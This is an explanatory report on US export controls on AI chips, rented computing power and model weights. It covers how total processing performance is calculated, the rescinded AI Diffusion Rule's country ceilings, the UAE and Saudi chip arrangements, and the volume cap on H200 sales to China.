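# Limits on exporting AI chips, computing power and model access: licences, laws and voluntary restraint

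## What can be limited, how it is measured, and who has the power to limit it

Export limits on artificial intelligence are the licences, laws, deals and company policies that restrict how much AI capability foreign buyers can get. The United States sets most of them, because American companies design the leading AI chips and the foreign factories that make those chips depend on American tools and software. China is the main target. The US government introduced its first broad controls on AI chips in October 2022, and has since tightened, loosened and again tightened them.

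AI capability can cross a border as a chip, as computing power, or as a finished model, and a government or company can limit it in any of these forms. Chips are the easiest to police because they have to be shipped and, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), only a few companies can make them.

Computing power is the work the chips do, and a customer can rent it over a network from a data centre in another country. Companies that mainly rent it out are called neoclouds. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces US export controls, used to advise that its rules did not cover this service because no chip reaches the customer, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). As a result, Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced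 chips, but it appeared that they could rent time on them in Malaysia or Singapore. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes demand falling in China and rising in neighbouring countries. Since November 2026 BIS has required a licence where the volume is large.

A developer can give others access to a finished model in two ways. It can hand over the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and whoever holds them can then run it independently. Or it can keep the weights and answer customers' queries over the internet, which lets it cut a customer off. A rival can still train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. The US government has tried once to put weights under general export control. In the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, BIS covered the weights of certain advanced closed models as well as large clusters of chips. It never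 enforced that rule, and in November 2026 it deleted the control-list entry for weights, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes. US export law therefore restricts AI mostly by controlling hardware.

### Why governments want limits and sellers resist them

The first reasons BIS gives for its export controls are military. Its press notice *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules* (2024) lists next-generation weapons, faster military planning and logistics, electronic warfare and signals intelligence, and then the surveillance of citizens. Misuse by people outside the military is a separate concern. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), in which BIS limited the memory that AI chips use, argued that advanced AI could make it easier for non-experts to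 develop weapons of mass destruction and could support powerful cyberattacks.

Keeping a lead in AI is a vaguer aim, and officials have used it to justify both tighter and looser limits. It is usually an argument for selling less, but BIS also invoked American technological superiority in January 2026 in a rule that made it easier to get a licence to sell fairly advanced chips to China (Federal Register, 2026).

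Sellers resist mainly because of the money. Becher (2025), in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, credits intense lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for the July 2025 reversal of the ban, which restored billions of dollars in potential revenue. Morrison Foerster reports that US partners as well as industry protested against the AI Diffusion Rule. Another objection is strategic: cutting China off speeds up the growth of a Chinese chip industry that needs nothing from America. BIS found that China had responded to the controls by funding domestic suppliers and building new factories, but also that Chinese leaders had wanted a self-sufficient chip industry for decades before the controls existed. The dispute is therefore over how much the controls add to an existing effort.

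### Counting a chip's speed

To tell a restricted chip from an ordinary one, BIS uses total processing performance, or TPP. The definition is in entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List, the catalogue of goods that can need a licence, and the text is in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

$$\text{TPP} = \sum_{\text{units}} 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length}$$

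MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that a processing unit can do per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), and AI models use enormous numbers of them. Datasheets count each multiply-accumulate as two operations, which is why the formula includes a factor of 2. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. A chip processes 8-bit numbers faster than 16-bit ones, and multiplying by the bit length roughly cancels the difference. If the results still differ between bit lengths, the highest is used.

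Anyone with a datasheet can therefore calculate TPP by multiplying the advertised operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length, without doubling again. In BIS's example, 600 trillion operations at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both come to 4,800. Makers often advertise speeds that assume the chip can skip over zeros ("sparsity"), but TPP counts only dense arithmetic, where it can't. Nvidia's headline 8-bit figure for the H100 is twice the dense figure, which is about 1,979 trillion operations a second and gives a TPP of 1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

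The speeds below are Nvidia's published peaks without sparsity, and the other figures come from multiplication. The B200 belongs to Blackwell, the chip generation after the H200's.

| Nvidia chip | 8-bit operations a second (trillions) | TPP | Compared with 4,800 | Compared with 21,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | about half | below |
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3.3 times | below |
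| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3.3 times | below |
| B200 | about 4,500 | about 36,000 | 7.5 times | above |

The 4,800 line comes from the stricter paragraph of the entry, 3A090.a, which covers any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, or with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the chip's advanced logic silicon. Without the density test, a buyer could combine many small chips that each have a TPP under 4,800. A milder paragraph, 3A090.b, covers chips below those thresholds that have either a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of at least 3.2. Both paragraphs exempt chips with a TPP under 4,800 that their makers neither design nor market for data centres, which includes most gaming cards.

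Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market, and the chip falls just below the licensing thresholds. Its TPP is 32 points short of 2,400, so a chip about 1.4% faster would have needed a licence under paragraph b. Its silicon measures about 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 2.9, below the threshold of 3.2.

BIS added the 21,000 TPP threshold in January 2026. Chips with a TPP above 4,800 still need a licence for China, but BIS will now consider an application on its merits if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth (the rate at which the chip reads its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The rule gives the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. AMD's published speeds give the MI325X a TPP of about 20,900, so BIS seems to have set the threshold to fit that chip. The B200 is well over the threshold.

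The second number, for memory, covers something TPP leaves out. The H100 and H200 have identical TPPs, but the H200 reads its memory about 40% faster. This matters a great deal when a model is answering users, because memory often limits its speed more than arithmetic does. Since December 2024, BIS has also controlled high-bandwidth memory sold on its own, using a separate measure.

The TPP of individual chips can be added together, so it can also measure a data centre. The November 2026 rule on rented computing applies above 12 million TPP, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That is about 760 H100s or 333 B200s.

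All of this relies on the maker's own claims, and BIS came to distrust some of them. A foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, may have no right to analyse its customer's design files, and BIS concluded that customers could misstate what their chips would do. Since January 2025, foundries and packaging firms have had to presume that any logic chip made with a 16/14-nanometre or finer process is a restricted data-centre chip. They can rebut the presumption if a designer whom BIS has approved or authorised vouches for the TPP, or if the foundry or an approved packager attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. A foundry can estimate the transistor count from the area of the silicon, without relying on a datasheet. BIS's earlier warning sign was more than 50 billion transistors together with high-bandwidth memory, until it found that chips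 with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance threshold.

### How a US export control works

In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which became law as part of a defence authorisation act, Congress gave the executive branch the power to keep a list of controlled goods, require licences for them and forbid unlicensed exports, for reasons of national security and foreign policy. The act covers goods leaving the United States, goods moving on from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. BIS uses this power to issue the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

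Suppose a seller wants to send H200s to a cloud company in Shanghai. The seller first classifies the chip, which falls under 3A090.a because its TPP is 15,832, and then checks the destination. The chip rules restrict Macau and the countries in Country Group D:5, which are under a US arms embargo and include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The shipment therefore needs a licence. It would need one even if it went to the company's French subsidiary, because the rules also cover companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a restricted country. Some other destinations require a licence too. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion (lawfully exported chips ending up with a buyer or in a place that the rules forbid).

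When a seller applies for a licence, the outcome depends heavily on the standard of review. Under a presumption of denial, BIS starts by assuming it will refuse. Under case-by-case review, BIS and the other reviewing agencies weigh the particular sale. The standard also affects whether sellers apply. BIS estimated that moving H200-class chips to case-by-case review would bring in about 100 more applications a year. That change covered only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. A seller who ships the same chip to Shanghai from a warehouse in a third country still faces a presumption of denial, as does one who sells it to a Chinese company's branch abroad.

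The seller must also check whether the buyer is on the Entity List, BIS's register of foreign organisations. Exports to listed organisations need a licence, which BIS usually refuses. Because the limit applies to the buyer, it can cover goods far less sensitive than an H200 and organisations in friendly countries. In January 2025 BIS added 16 entities over chip manufacture, 14 in China and two in Singapore.

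BIS can also require a licence for a particular export without changing its lists, by sending one company an "is informed" letter. In the best-known case, the government told Nvidia in April 2025 that it needed a licence to export its H20 chip to China, although the chip did not meet any threshold in 3A090, and sales stopped.

These controls would achieve little if they covered only goods made in America, because foreign factories make most of the chips. BIS therefore uses foreign direct product rules. Under these, a product made entirely abroad, with no American parts, falls under US control if it is the direct product of American technology or software, or if it is made on equipment that is. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* calls even the basic version "a pretty long reach for jurisdiction". Each rule applies to a set combination of goods, destinations and users. The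 rule for advanced computing chips applies worldwide, a scope BIS kept in November 2026 when it threw out most of the AI Diffusion Rule. A Chinese factory that exceeded BIS's chip thresholds without American technology would be making chips outside these rules, though BIS has said that doing so is extremely challenging.

BIS first combined these controls for AI chips in its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), parts of which took effect on 7 October 2022, six days before publication. The rule created entry 3A090, required a licence to send the chips it described to China, and added two foreign direct product rules. Its test combined processing speed with interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with its neighbours, so Nvidia made versions for China with slower interconnect. BIS decided that some chips outside the test could train AI models almost as well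 as those inside it. In October 2023, its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rewrote the entry into the present paragraphs a and b. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), the two main changes were that performance density replaced interconnect speed and that the licence requirement was extended to 43 countries, to stop chips reaching China through third parties. BIS added 13 more Chinese entities to the Entity List at the same time. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fall below the new thresholds.

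### Who can undo a limit, and how fast

Limits that look alike to a buyer can rest on very different footings. The table runs from the hardest to undo to the easiest.

| Instrument | Who can undo it | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress with the president's signature, or two-thirds of both houses without it | Months at best, often years |
| Agency rule | BIS, on instructions from the White House | The day a new rule appears, or sooner if BIS stops enforcing |
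| Letter to one company | BIS, by a second letter or by granting the licences | Days |
| Negotiated deal | Either side | As soon as one side drops it |
| Voluntary policy | The company's own management | At once, with no duty to announce it |

The statute is much harder to change than anything made under it. US agencies normally have to publish a proposal, take comments and wait before a rule takes effect, but the 2018 Act exempts export controls from these steps. The January 2026 rule replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review on the day it was published, and a later administration could reverse it just as quickly.

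BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule even faster. It issued the rule in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, and announced in May that it would not enforce it. The formal rescission came eighteen months later. Until then the text stayed on the books, and Morrison Foerster says it was unclear which parts still applied, because some restated older guidance. How long a limit lasts can therefore depend more on willingness to enforce it than on its text, and that decision may not be up to BIS. The bureau's announcement of the remote access rule, BIS (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of a split within the government.

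A rule cannot lawfully go further than the Act that authorises it. WilmerHale's lawyers think the remote access rule may do so, because the Act covers exports of items and renting out computing power is a service. BIS had backed a bill in Congress on remote access, apparently believing it needed the extra authority.

A letter binds only the company that receives it, and the government can lift the restriction without any public process. The halt on Nvidia's H20 sales lasted three months, until the government assured the company in July 2025 that sales could resume.

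Deals are a newer instrument. Becher recounts that the US government announced a 15% fee on those same sales to China in August 2025. In December, according to ABC News, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States. He called the payment a tariff. Such deals give the government a share of every sale it permits, which puts the officials who decide on licences in an awkward position. They also don't guarantee sales, since Beijing has warned Chinese companies against buying American chips.

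A voluntary policy is formally the weakest kind of limit. A company can choose to sell less abroad than the law allows, or to refuse certain customers, but its policy can't permit sales the law forbids. BIS can't punish a company for abandoning its policy. Unless the promise is in a contract, customers and rivals can't enforce it either. A competitor that made no such promise is free to take the sale.

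## Ceilings for whole countries: the AI Diffusion Rule and the Gulf agreements

Most export controls deal with one sale at a time. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped how much AI computing power most countries could import, but BIS stopped it before any company had to comply. Since then the US government has dealt with the Gulf states individually, and its largest known arrangements there are with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia.

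The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave its reasons in *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Its earlier rules kept even small numbers of chips away from China. By 2025 it was also worried about large numbers of chips in other places, because Chinese companies were buying restricted chips through subsidiaries in countries that needed no licence, and because anyone with a big enough cluster anywhere could train a model close to the best American ones.

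### How the rule sorted countries

Exporting a chip in paragraph 3A090.a, the more strictly controlled class, to any country would have required a licence or an exemption. How easy it was to get one would have depended on the buyer's country.

Buyers in 18 allied countries and territories needed no licence: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. BIS chose places whose governments worked to prevent diversion and whose companies would use AI in ways that served shared interests. A buyer's ultimate parent company also had to be based in one of these places or the United States, so the German subsidiary of an Indian company did not qualify. Buyers had to certify that they would not pass the chips to outsiders, or rent outsiders enough computing power to train the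 most advanced models.

Nothing changed for the restricted countries, and BIS continued to presume that it would deny licences for them. The ceilings applied to every other country, a middle group that included India, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland, the Gulf states and most members of the European Union.

Each middle-group buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, as long as the seller shipped directly and collected a certificate. Larger orders needed a licence. BIS would presume approval until the country's licensed chips reached 790 million TPP, the limit for 2025 through 2027, and would refuse after that. If the country's government gave the United States satisfactory assurances about protecting the chips, BIS could as much as double the limit. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* puts the standard and doubled limits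 at roughly 50,000 and 100,000 high-end chips.

The third way was for a data centre company to win BIS's approval as an operator. A company from the middle group could become a "national" operator, with its own ceiling in each country where it built. That ceiling rose from 633 million TPP in early 2025, equivalent to about 40,000 H100 chips, to 5.064 billion in 2027, or about 320,000 chips. BIS aimed to keep each national operator about a year, or one generation, behind the cluster needed to train the most advanced models.

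| Ceiling | TPP | In H100s | In B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | about 1,700 | about 750 |
| Country allocation, 2025–2027 | 790 million | about 49,900 | about 21,900 |
| Country allocation with full increase | 1.58 billion | about 99,800 | about 43,900 |
| National operator in one country, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | about 100,000 | about 44,000 |
| National operator in one country, 2027 | 5.06 billion | about 320,000 | about 141,000 |

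Companies based in the United States or the allied group could apply for "universal" status, which let them build almost anywhere outside the restricted countries on a single approval. They could place no more than 25% of all the AI computing power they owned outside the United States and the allied group, and no more than 7% in any one country outside them. American companies also had to keep at least half of their total in the United States.

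An American cloud company that owned the equivalent of one million H100s could put at most 500,000 of them abroad, at most 250,000 in the middle group as a whole and at most 70,000 in a single country such as Brazil. Those 70,000 would exceed Brazil's entire licensed allocation and would not count against it, because BIS planned to count only licensed chips. The quickest way for a middle-group country to host a lot of computing power was therefore to invite an American company to put its own chips there.

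### Filling an allocation

Poland, for example, was in the middle group. Its universities and smaller companies could each buy up to about 1,700 H100s a year under the small-order exemption without using any of the national allocation.

Suppose a Polish cloud company orders 20,000 H100s. It attaches the purchase order to its licence application, because BIS wanted proof of a real sale, and it has a year to take delivery. The order uses 20,000 × 15,832 = 316.6 million TPP, or 40% of the allocation. Another 29,898 H100s would fit before BIS started refusing applications.

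The next buyer wants B200s, at about 36,000 TPP each. The remaining 473.4 million TPP is enough for about 13,100 of them. Poland ends up with about 33,100 chips, compared with 49,898 if it had bought only H100s or 21,900 if it had bought only B200s. Each B200 uses more of the allocation than an H100, so the total TPP, which is what BIS was counting, is practically the same in all three cases.

Once the allocation was full, Poland's government could offer assurances, a Polish company could apply to become a national operator, or an American company could build there. Chips that broke, left the country or were resold would also stop counting, making room for replacements. The 790 million would not grow before 2028, while the clusters used to train leading models were growing every year. By 2027 the allocation would have been less than a sixth of what a single national operator could install.

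### Objections and replies

BIS under the Trump administration adopted most of the critics' case. According to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), the bureau complained in May 2025 of needless burdens on industry, partners pushed down to "second-tier" status and "stifled American innovation". According to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls*, several prominent American technology companies had attacked the rule for hurting business while doing little for security, but other AI companies had publicly supported it.

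The complaint about allies was that the rule put Germany in the allied group but left out Poland and Portugal, which belong to the same military alliance and single market. BIS had a partial answer in the larger allocation for governments that gave assurances, although the list of such countries was blank when the rule came out. The rule also did not restrict online access to American models, so a Polish hospital could have gone on using the best of them. Poland would have lost some of its freedom to own large clusters and train leading models at home. Whether that is a serious harm depends on whether a country wants its own AI industry or only wants to use AI.

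Critics also warned that buyers who could not get American chips would turn to Chinese ones. That depends on China having chips to spare. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year and would deliver most or all of them inside China. His estimate, which came from the administration that had just dropped the rule, makes the warning look weak for 2025. The risk would have grown as Chinese output rose, because the allocation was fixed until the end of 2027. On the day BIS announced the end of the Diffusion Rule, it tried to discourage such purchases in a different way, by warning companies that using certain advanced Chinese chips anywhere in the world could break US export law.

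BIS estimated that the rule would add about 800 filings, a tiny number for a worldwide licensing system. But filings were only part of the work. A universal operator would have had to notify BIS 180 days before chips went to a new data centre, and BIS described the approval process for operators as "intensive". The small-order exemption would have spared most ordinary buyers, so the burden would have fallen mainly on the rule's targets, companies building large data centres.

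### From non-enforcement to rescission

BIS dropped the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, and promised a replacement. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025) notes that the press had expected the announcement during President Trump's trip to the Middle East that week, when American executives were there looking for AI deals.

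In February 2026 the Commerce Department sent other agencies a draft replacement rule whose requirements depended on the size of the project, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. Orders of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, a later version of Blackwell, would have had quick approval. Mid-sized buyers would have needed clearance before they could apply, and would have had to accept inspections by US officials. Any organisation planning 200,000 or more GB300s in one country would probably have needed its government to negotiate with Washington, and would have had to invest in American AI infrastructure. The department withdrew the draft in March without explanation. An unnamed official said it had never got beyond an early stage.

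In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that the administration no longer intended to replace the Diffusion Rule, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). The formal rescission took effect on 19 November 2026, as part of the rule on rented computing power. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rescission removed the country allocations, the small-order exemption and the operator approvals.

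### The Gulf agreements

Negotiated limits in the Gulf predate the Diffusion Rule. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser. US officials had worried about G42's links to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. The investment therefore came with an assurance agreement, which Microsoft called binding and said it had developed in consultation with both governments. The agreement committed the companies to following US and international rules on trade, security and responsible AI, and G42 had by then agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. The companies did not publish the text, so outsiders can't see exactly what the consequences of a breach would be or how much power the US government has under the agreement.

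The government had firmer control over the chips, because exports to the UAE needed licences. In November 2025 Microsoft said that it had built up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips in the UAE under licences from the Biden administration, and that new licences allowed it to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more. An A100 has a TPP of about 5,000, so the two together come to roughly 410 million TPP, a little over half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let the whole country import under ordinary licences.

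During Trump's visit to the United Arab Emirates in May 2025, the two governments announced a framework for cooperation on AI. The press reported that a draft agreement would allow the country to import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year until at least 2027. About a fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies building data centres there. If all the chips were B200s, 500,000 would come to 18 billion TPP a year, nearly 23 times the three-year allocation in the Diffusion Rule. This comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because American operators would have had their own ceilings under the rule. G42's reported share alone would have passed the rule's 2027 ceiling for a national operator in the second year.

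The first large approvals for Gulf companies were much smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised exports equivalent to up to 35,000 GB300s each to G42 and Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. Counted at the B200's TPP, which is lower than a GB300's, each approval came to about 1.26 billion TPP. The department said both companies had to meet strict security and reporting requirements, but did not describe them in detail. Nvidia had announced in May that Humain planned to install several hundred thousand of its chips over five years, but this sales plan carried no permission to export.

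Tom's Hardware reports that the licences for Nvidia and Cerebras, another American chip maker, to supply the UAE and Saudi Arabia also required buyers to invest a dollar in the United States for each dollar they spent on AI infrastructure at home. This condition doubles the cost of a project and does nothing to stop chips being diverted.

BIS then greatly widened the UAE's access to advanced chips. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), in force from 10 July 2026, lets approved recipients there receive them without a licence and with no limit on quantity. The approved recipients include UAE government agencies, among them the armed forces, as well as G42, its cloud company Core42, and eight American companies with their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing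 Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) says that potentially significant additional exports could follow.

The approval for G42 and Core42 lapses on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts. BIS explained that if they had not "become U.S. companies" by then, they would have to apply again. Other companies can ask to join the list. The Secretary of Commerce decides within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser, and considers US security and foreign policy interests and the applicant's compliance record. The list sets no security standard for data centres. General prohibitions on dangerous users and uses still apply to everyone on it.

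BIS moved the UAE into a more trusted class of countries, which would have freed it from the chip licence requirement that BIS was actually enforcing. To keep the requirement for companies that were not on the list, BIS said it would continue to enforce the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence clause against the UAE. For four months, unlisted Emirati buyers were almost the only ones in a trusted country to whom BIS still applied that part of the abandoned rule. The November 2026 rule gave the requirement its own legal basis, and Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) says BIS now reviews those buyers' applications under a presumption of approval.

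| Arrangement | Chip number | How much is public | What binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and G42 assurances, 2024 | None announced | A summary | An agreement that Microsoft calls binding |
| US–UAE framework, 2025 | Up to 500,000 a year, as reported from a draft | The announcement; the number comes from the press | Nothing in BIS's rules sets the number |
| Approvals for G42 and Humain, 2025 | Up to 35,000 GB300s or equivalent each | The totals, without the detailed conditions | The terms of the licences |
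| UAE list, 2026 | None | The full text | BIS's regulations, until BIS changes them |

The 500,000 figure may still guide officials in both countries as a political understanding, but no rule stops a listed company from importing more.

### A formula against a negotiated number

The Diffusion Rule was far more predictable on paper than the understanding with the UAE. A company in São Paulo or Warsaw could look up its country's allocation through 2027, and a national operator could look up its ceiling for each quarter. But published limits help buyers plan only if the next administration keeps them, and the formula lasted four months. The understanding with the UAE has survived for more than a year and a half, although G42 can't be sure of its own position beyond April 2027.

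Fairness is harder to judge. The formula gave India, with more than 1.4 billion people, the same 790 million TPP as Luxembourg, with fewer than 700,000, so Luxembourg's ceiling per person was more than 2,000 times India's. Still, every government in the middle group faced the same published ceiling and could ask for the same increase. For the UAE's terms, BIS cited the country's role as a military partner against Iran and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States, which few other countries could match. Kenya, for example, would have nothing comparable to offer even if its controls on diversion were excellent.

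A formula is also easier for outsiders to check. BIS planned to add up the TPP in approved licence applications and publish how much of each allocation was left, so rivals, journalists and members of Congress could have followed the count. But the count would have shown only what BIS had approved, not where the chips were a year later. Owners would also have had a reason to report chips as lost or resold, since that freed up room in the allocation.

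Bilateral deals can in principle do better, because a government that badly wants chips may agree to inspections that would be hard to impose on every country through a general rule. This happens to some extent in the UAE, where BIS keeps an export control officer and works with local authorities. But BIS also loses information, because a company on the list no longer has to state in a licence application how many chips it wants and what they are for. BIS expects about 50 fewer applications a year because of the July rule. If the UAE imported more than 500,000 chips in a year, the public would have no official ceiling to compare the total with, and probably no official total.

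## Licences with a volume limit: selling the H20 and H200 to China

The Diffusion Rule would have given China no allocation. By May 2026 BIS had licensed more computing power for Chinese companies than the rule would have let India or Poland import under ordinary licences in three years. BIS approved these licences one application at a time, under a cap that depends on how many of the same chips Americans have bought.

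### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia's H20 is slow at arithmetic, but by Nvidia's published figures it reads memory at about 4,000 gigabytes a second, faster than the H100, which makes it useful for running trained models. The Trump administration restricted its sale to China by letter in April 2025. In July the administration reversed course and also cleared AMD to resume selling its comparable MI308, according to Becher.

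John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House of Representatives' select committee on China, objected at once. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* describes his letter to the Commerce Secretary. He argued that the H20 was far better than anything Huawei could make, above all in memory, and that Tencent had reportedly trained a large model on H20s, using a cluster big enough to count as a restricted supercomputer under US rules. He asked for a moving standard, set just above what Chinese factories could produce in volume, rather than a return to the ban. The administration later adopted a different moving limit, tied to American sales.

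President Trump cleared the H200 for sale to China on 8 December 2025, with the government taking 25% of the revenue, up from 15% for the H20. He said the same approach would apply to AMD, Intel and others. The H200's total processing performance (TPP) is 6.7 times the H20's.

Moolenaar wrote again four days later. According to The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump's decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*, he challenged one reported reason for the decision, that Huawei's chips were catching up. He wrote that Huawei had made those gains with a chip it obtained illegally through shell companies, and that its next chip would be worse because it would have to rely on Chinese factories. He also argued that total computing power matters more than the efficiency of each chip. If he is right, the number of chips BIS licenses matters more than which model it picks.

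### What an applicant has to prove

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January. To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200, at 4,800 gigabytes a second, and the MI325X, at about 6,000, are both below the bandwidth limit, according to their makers' figures. The seller must also certify many details of the sale.

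| Subject | What the seller must show | What BIS can check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | The chip matches the specifications in the application | A US laboratory's tests |
| Volume | Exports of the chip to China and Macau stay at or below half of US purchases for use at home, measured in TPP | The seller's own sales data |
| American supply | The sale delays no US customer's order for advanced chips and diverts no foundry capacity from US users | Complaints from US customers |
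| Users | No military, intelligence or weapons users, and no one on the Entity List, will use the chips, even remotely | The buyer's account of its screening, and a list of remote users |
| Security | The buyer has physical safeguards | The buyer's description of them |

Testing is the firmest of these conditions. An independent, US-headquartered laboratory must test the chips in the United States before export, and it can't have a financial stake in the deal beyond its fee. It may test a sample that it picks from each batch. BIS can withdraw a laboratory's approval at any time and for any reason, which suspends case-by-case review for the laboratory's clients until they find another laboratory.

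Customer screening depends much more on the buyer. A Chinese cloud company must explain how it would keep barred users off the chips, and the seller must give BIS a list of intended remote users who are located in China or seven other countries, or whose parent companies are located there. Read literally, that would cover nearly every customer a Chinese cloud company meant to rent the chips to. A buyer that rents out computing power must also agree not to let barred parties use models trained on the chips, and not to pass those models' weights to anyone not named in the application without BIS's permission.

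*Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, calls it unrealistic to expect Alibaba to screen out and report customers against the Communist Party's wishes, especially as Chinese law obliges companies to assist the military and security services. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), adds that the threat of withholding future chips is weak against a buyer who already has hundreds of thousands. Both objections are strong. The user conditions give BIS a reason to reject an application that looks bad on paper, but little power over what happens afterwards in a Chinese data centre.

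Read strictly, the supply condition would stop almost every sale. The H200 uses the same Taiwanese production lines as Nvidia's better Blackwell chips. CNAS quotes the chief executive of TSMC, which runs those lines, as putting its advanced capacity at "about three times short" of demand, and a leading maker of high-bandwidth memory had sold out through 2026. A seller probably could not make hundreds of thousands of extra H200s without taking capacity from other customers. McGuire concludes in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, that a strict reading would block most or all exports, while a loose one would address none of the original worries. BIS later approved large volumes, so it evidently did not take the strictest reading.

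Congress has heard testimony that Chinese buyers commented on the draft licence conditions. It is unclear whether their comments changed anything.

If a sale fails one of these tests, BIS reviews the application under a presumption of denial but can still approve it. CNAS therefore treats the rule as a statement of current policy that the administration could revise or exceed at any time.

### A cap that grows with American sales

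For each chip, BIS compares total exports to China and Macau with total sales to American customers since the chip's launch:

$$\text{most TPP that can go to China} = \tfrac{1}{2} \times \text{TPP shipped to US customers for use at home}$$

The limit on H200 sales to China is half the running total of H200s that American buyers have bought, so it can't fall. Purchases still count after the buyers scrap the chips or replace them with better ones.

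CNAS calculated the starting figure from sales estimates by the research group Epoch AI. Nvidia had sold about 2 million H200s by the end of 2025, and CNAS assumed that 85% of them, or 1.7 million, went to American customers. Half of that is 850,000. AMD had sold MI325Xs with the computing power of 97,000 H200s, which add about 41,000 by the same calculation, for a total of about 890,000 H200-equivalents. McGuire assumed that all 2 million H200s had stayed in the United States, and so put the cap at around a million.

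IAPS expected the cap to rise by about 150,000 chips a quarter at first, which implies that Americans would keep buying 300,000 a quarter. The table shows the results from a round starting figure of 1.8 million.

| Date | Bought in the US since launch (H200-equivalents) | Cap for China |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 1.8 million | 900,000 |
| April 2026, at IAPS's pace | 2.1 million | 1.05 million |
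| January 2027, at IAPS's pace | 3.0 million | 1.5 million |
| January 2027, if US purchases had stopped | 1.8 million | 900,000 |

BIS counts US sales up to the date of the application, so at the sales pace IAPS assumed, a seller could raise its limit by 600,000 chips by waiting a year to apply. CNAS expected hardly any growth, because American buyers had switched to newer chips in early 2025. CNAS is probably closer to right, since IAPS took its growth rate from Nvidia's 2024 production, when sales of this generation were near their peak. IAPS also expected a plateau later.

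So the formula behaves much like a fixed number for an ageing chip, but it would not for a chip that Americans are still buying in bulk. McGuire calculated that if BIS extended the formula to the GB300 in 2027, China could buy 2.5 million of them. Even at the B200's lower TPP, those chips would total 90 billion TPP, more than six times the January 2026 cap.

The formula also prevents sellers from using this route for a model designed for China with just under 21,000 TPP, unless Americans buy it as well. A chip sold only in China, as Nvidia intended the H20 to be, would have no American sales, so its limit, half of those sales, would be zero.

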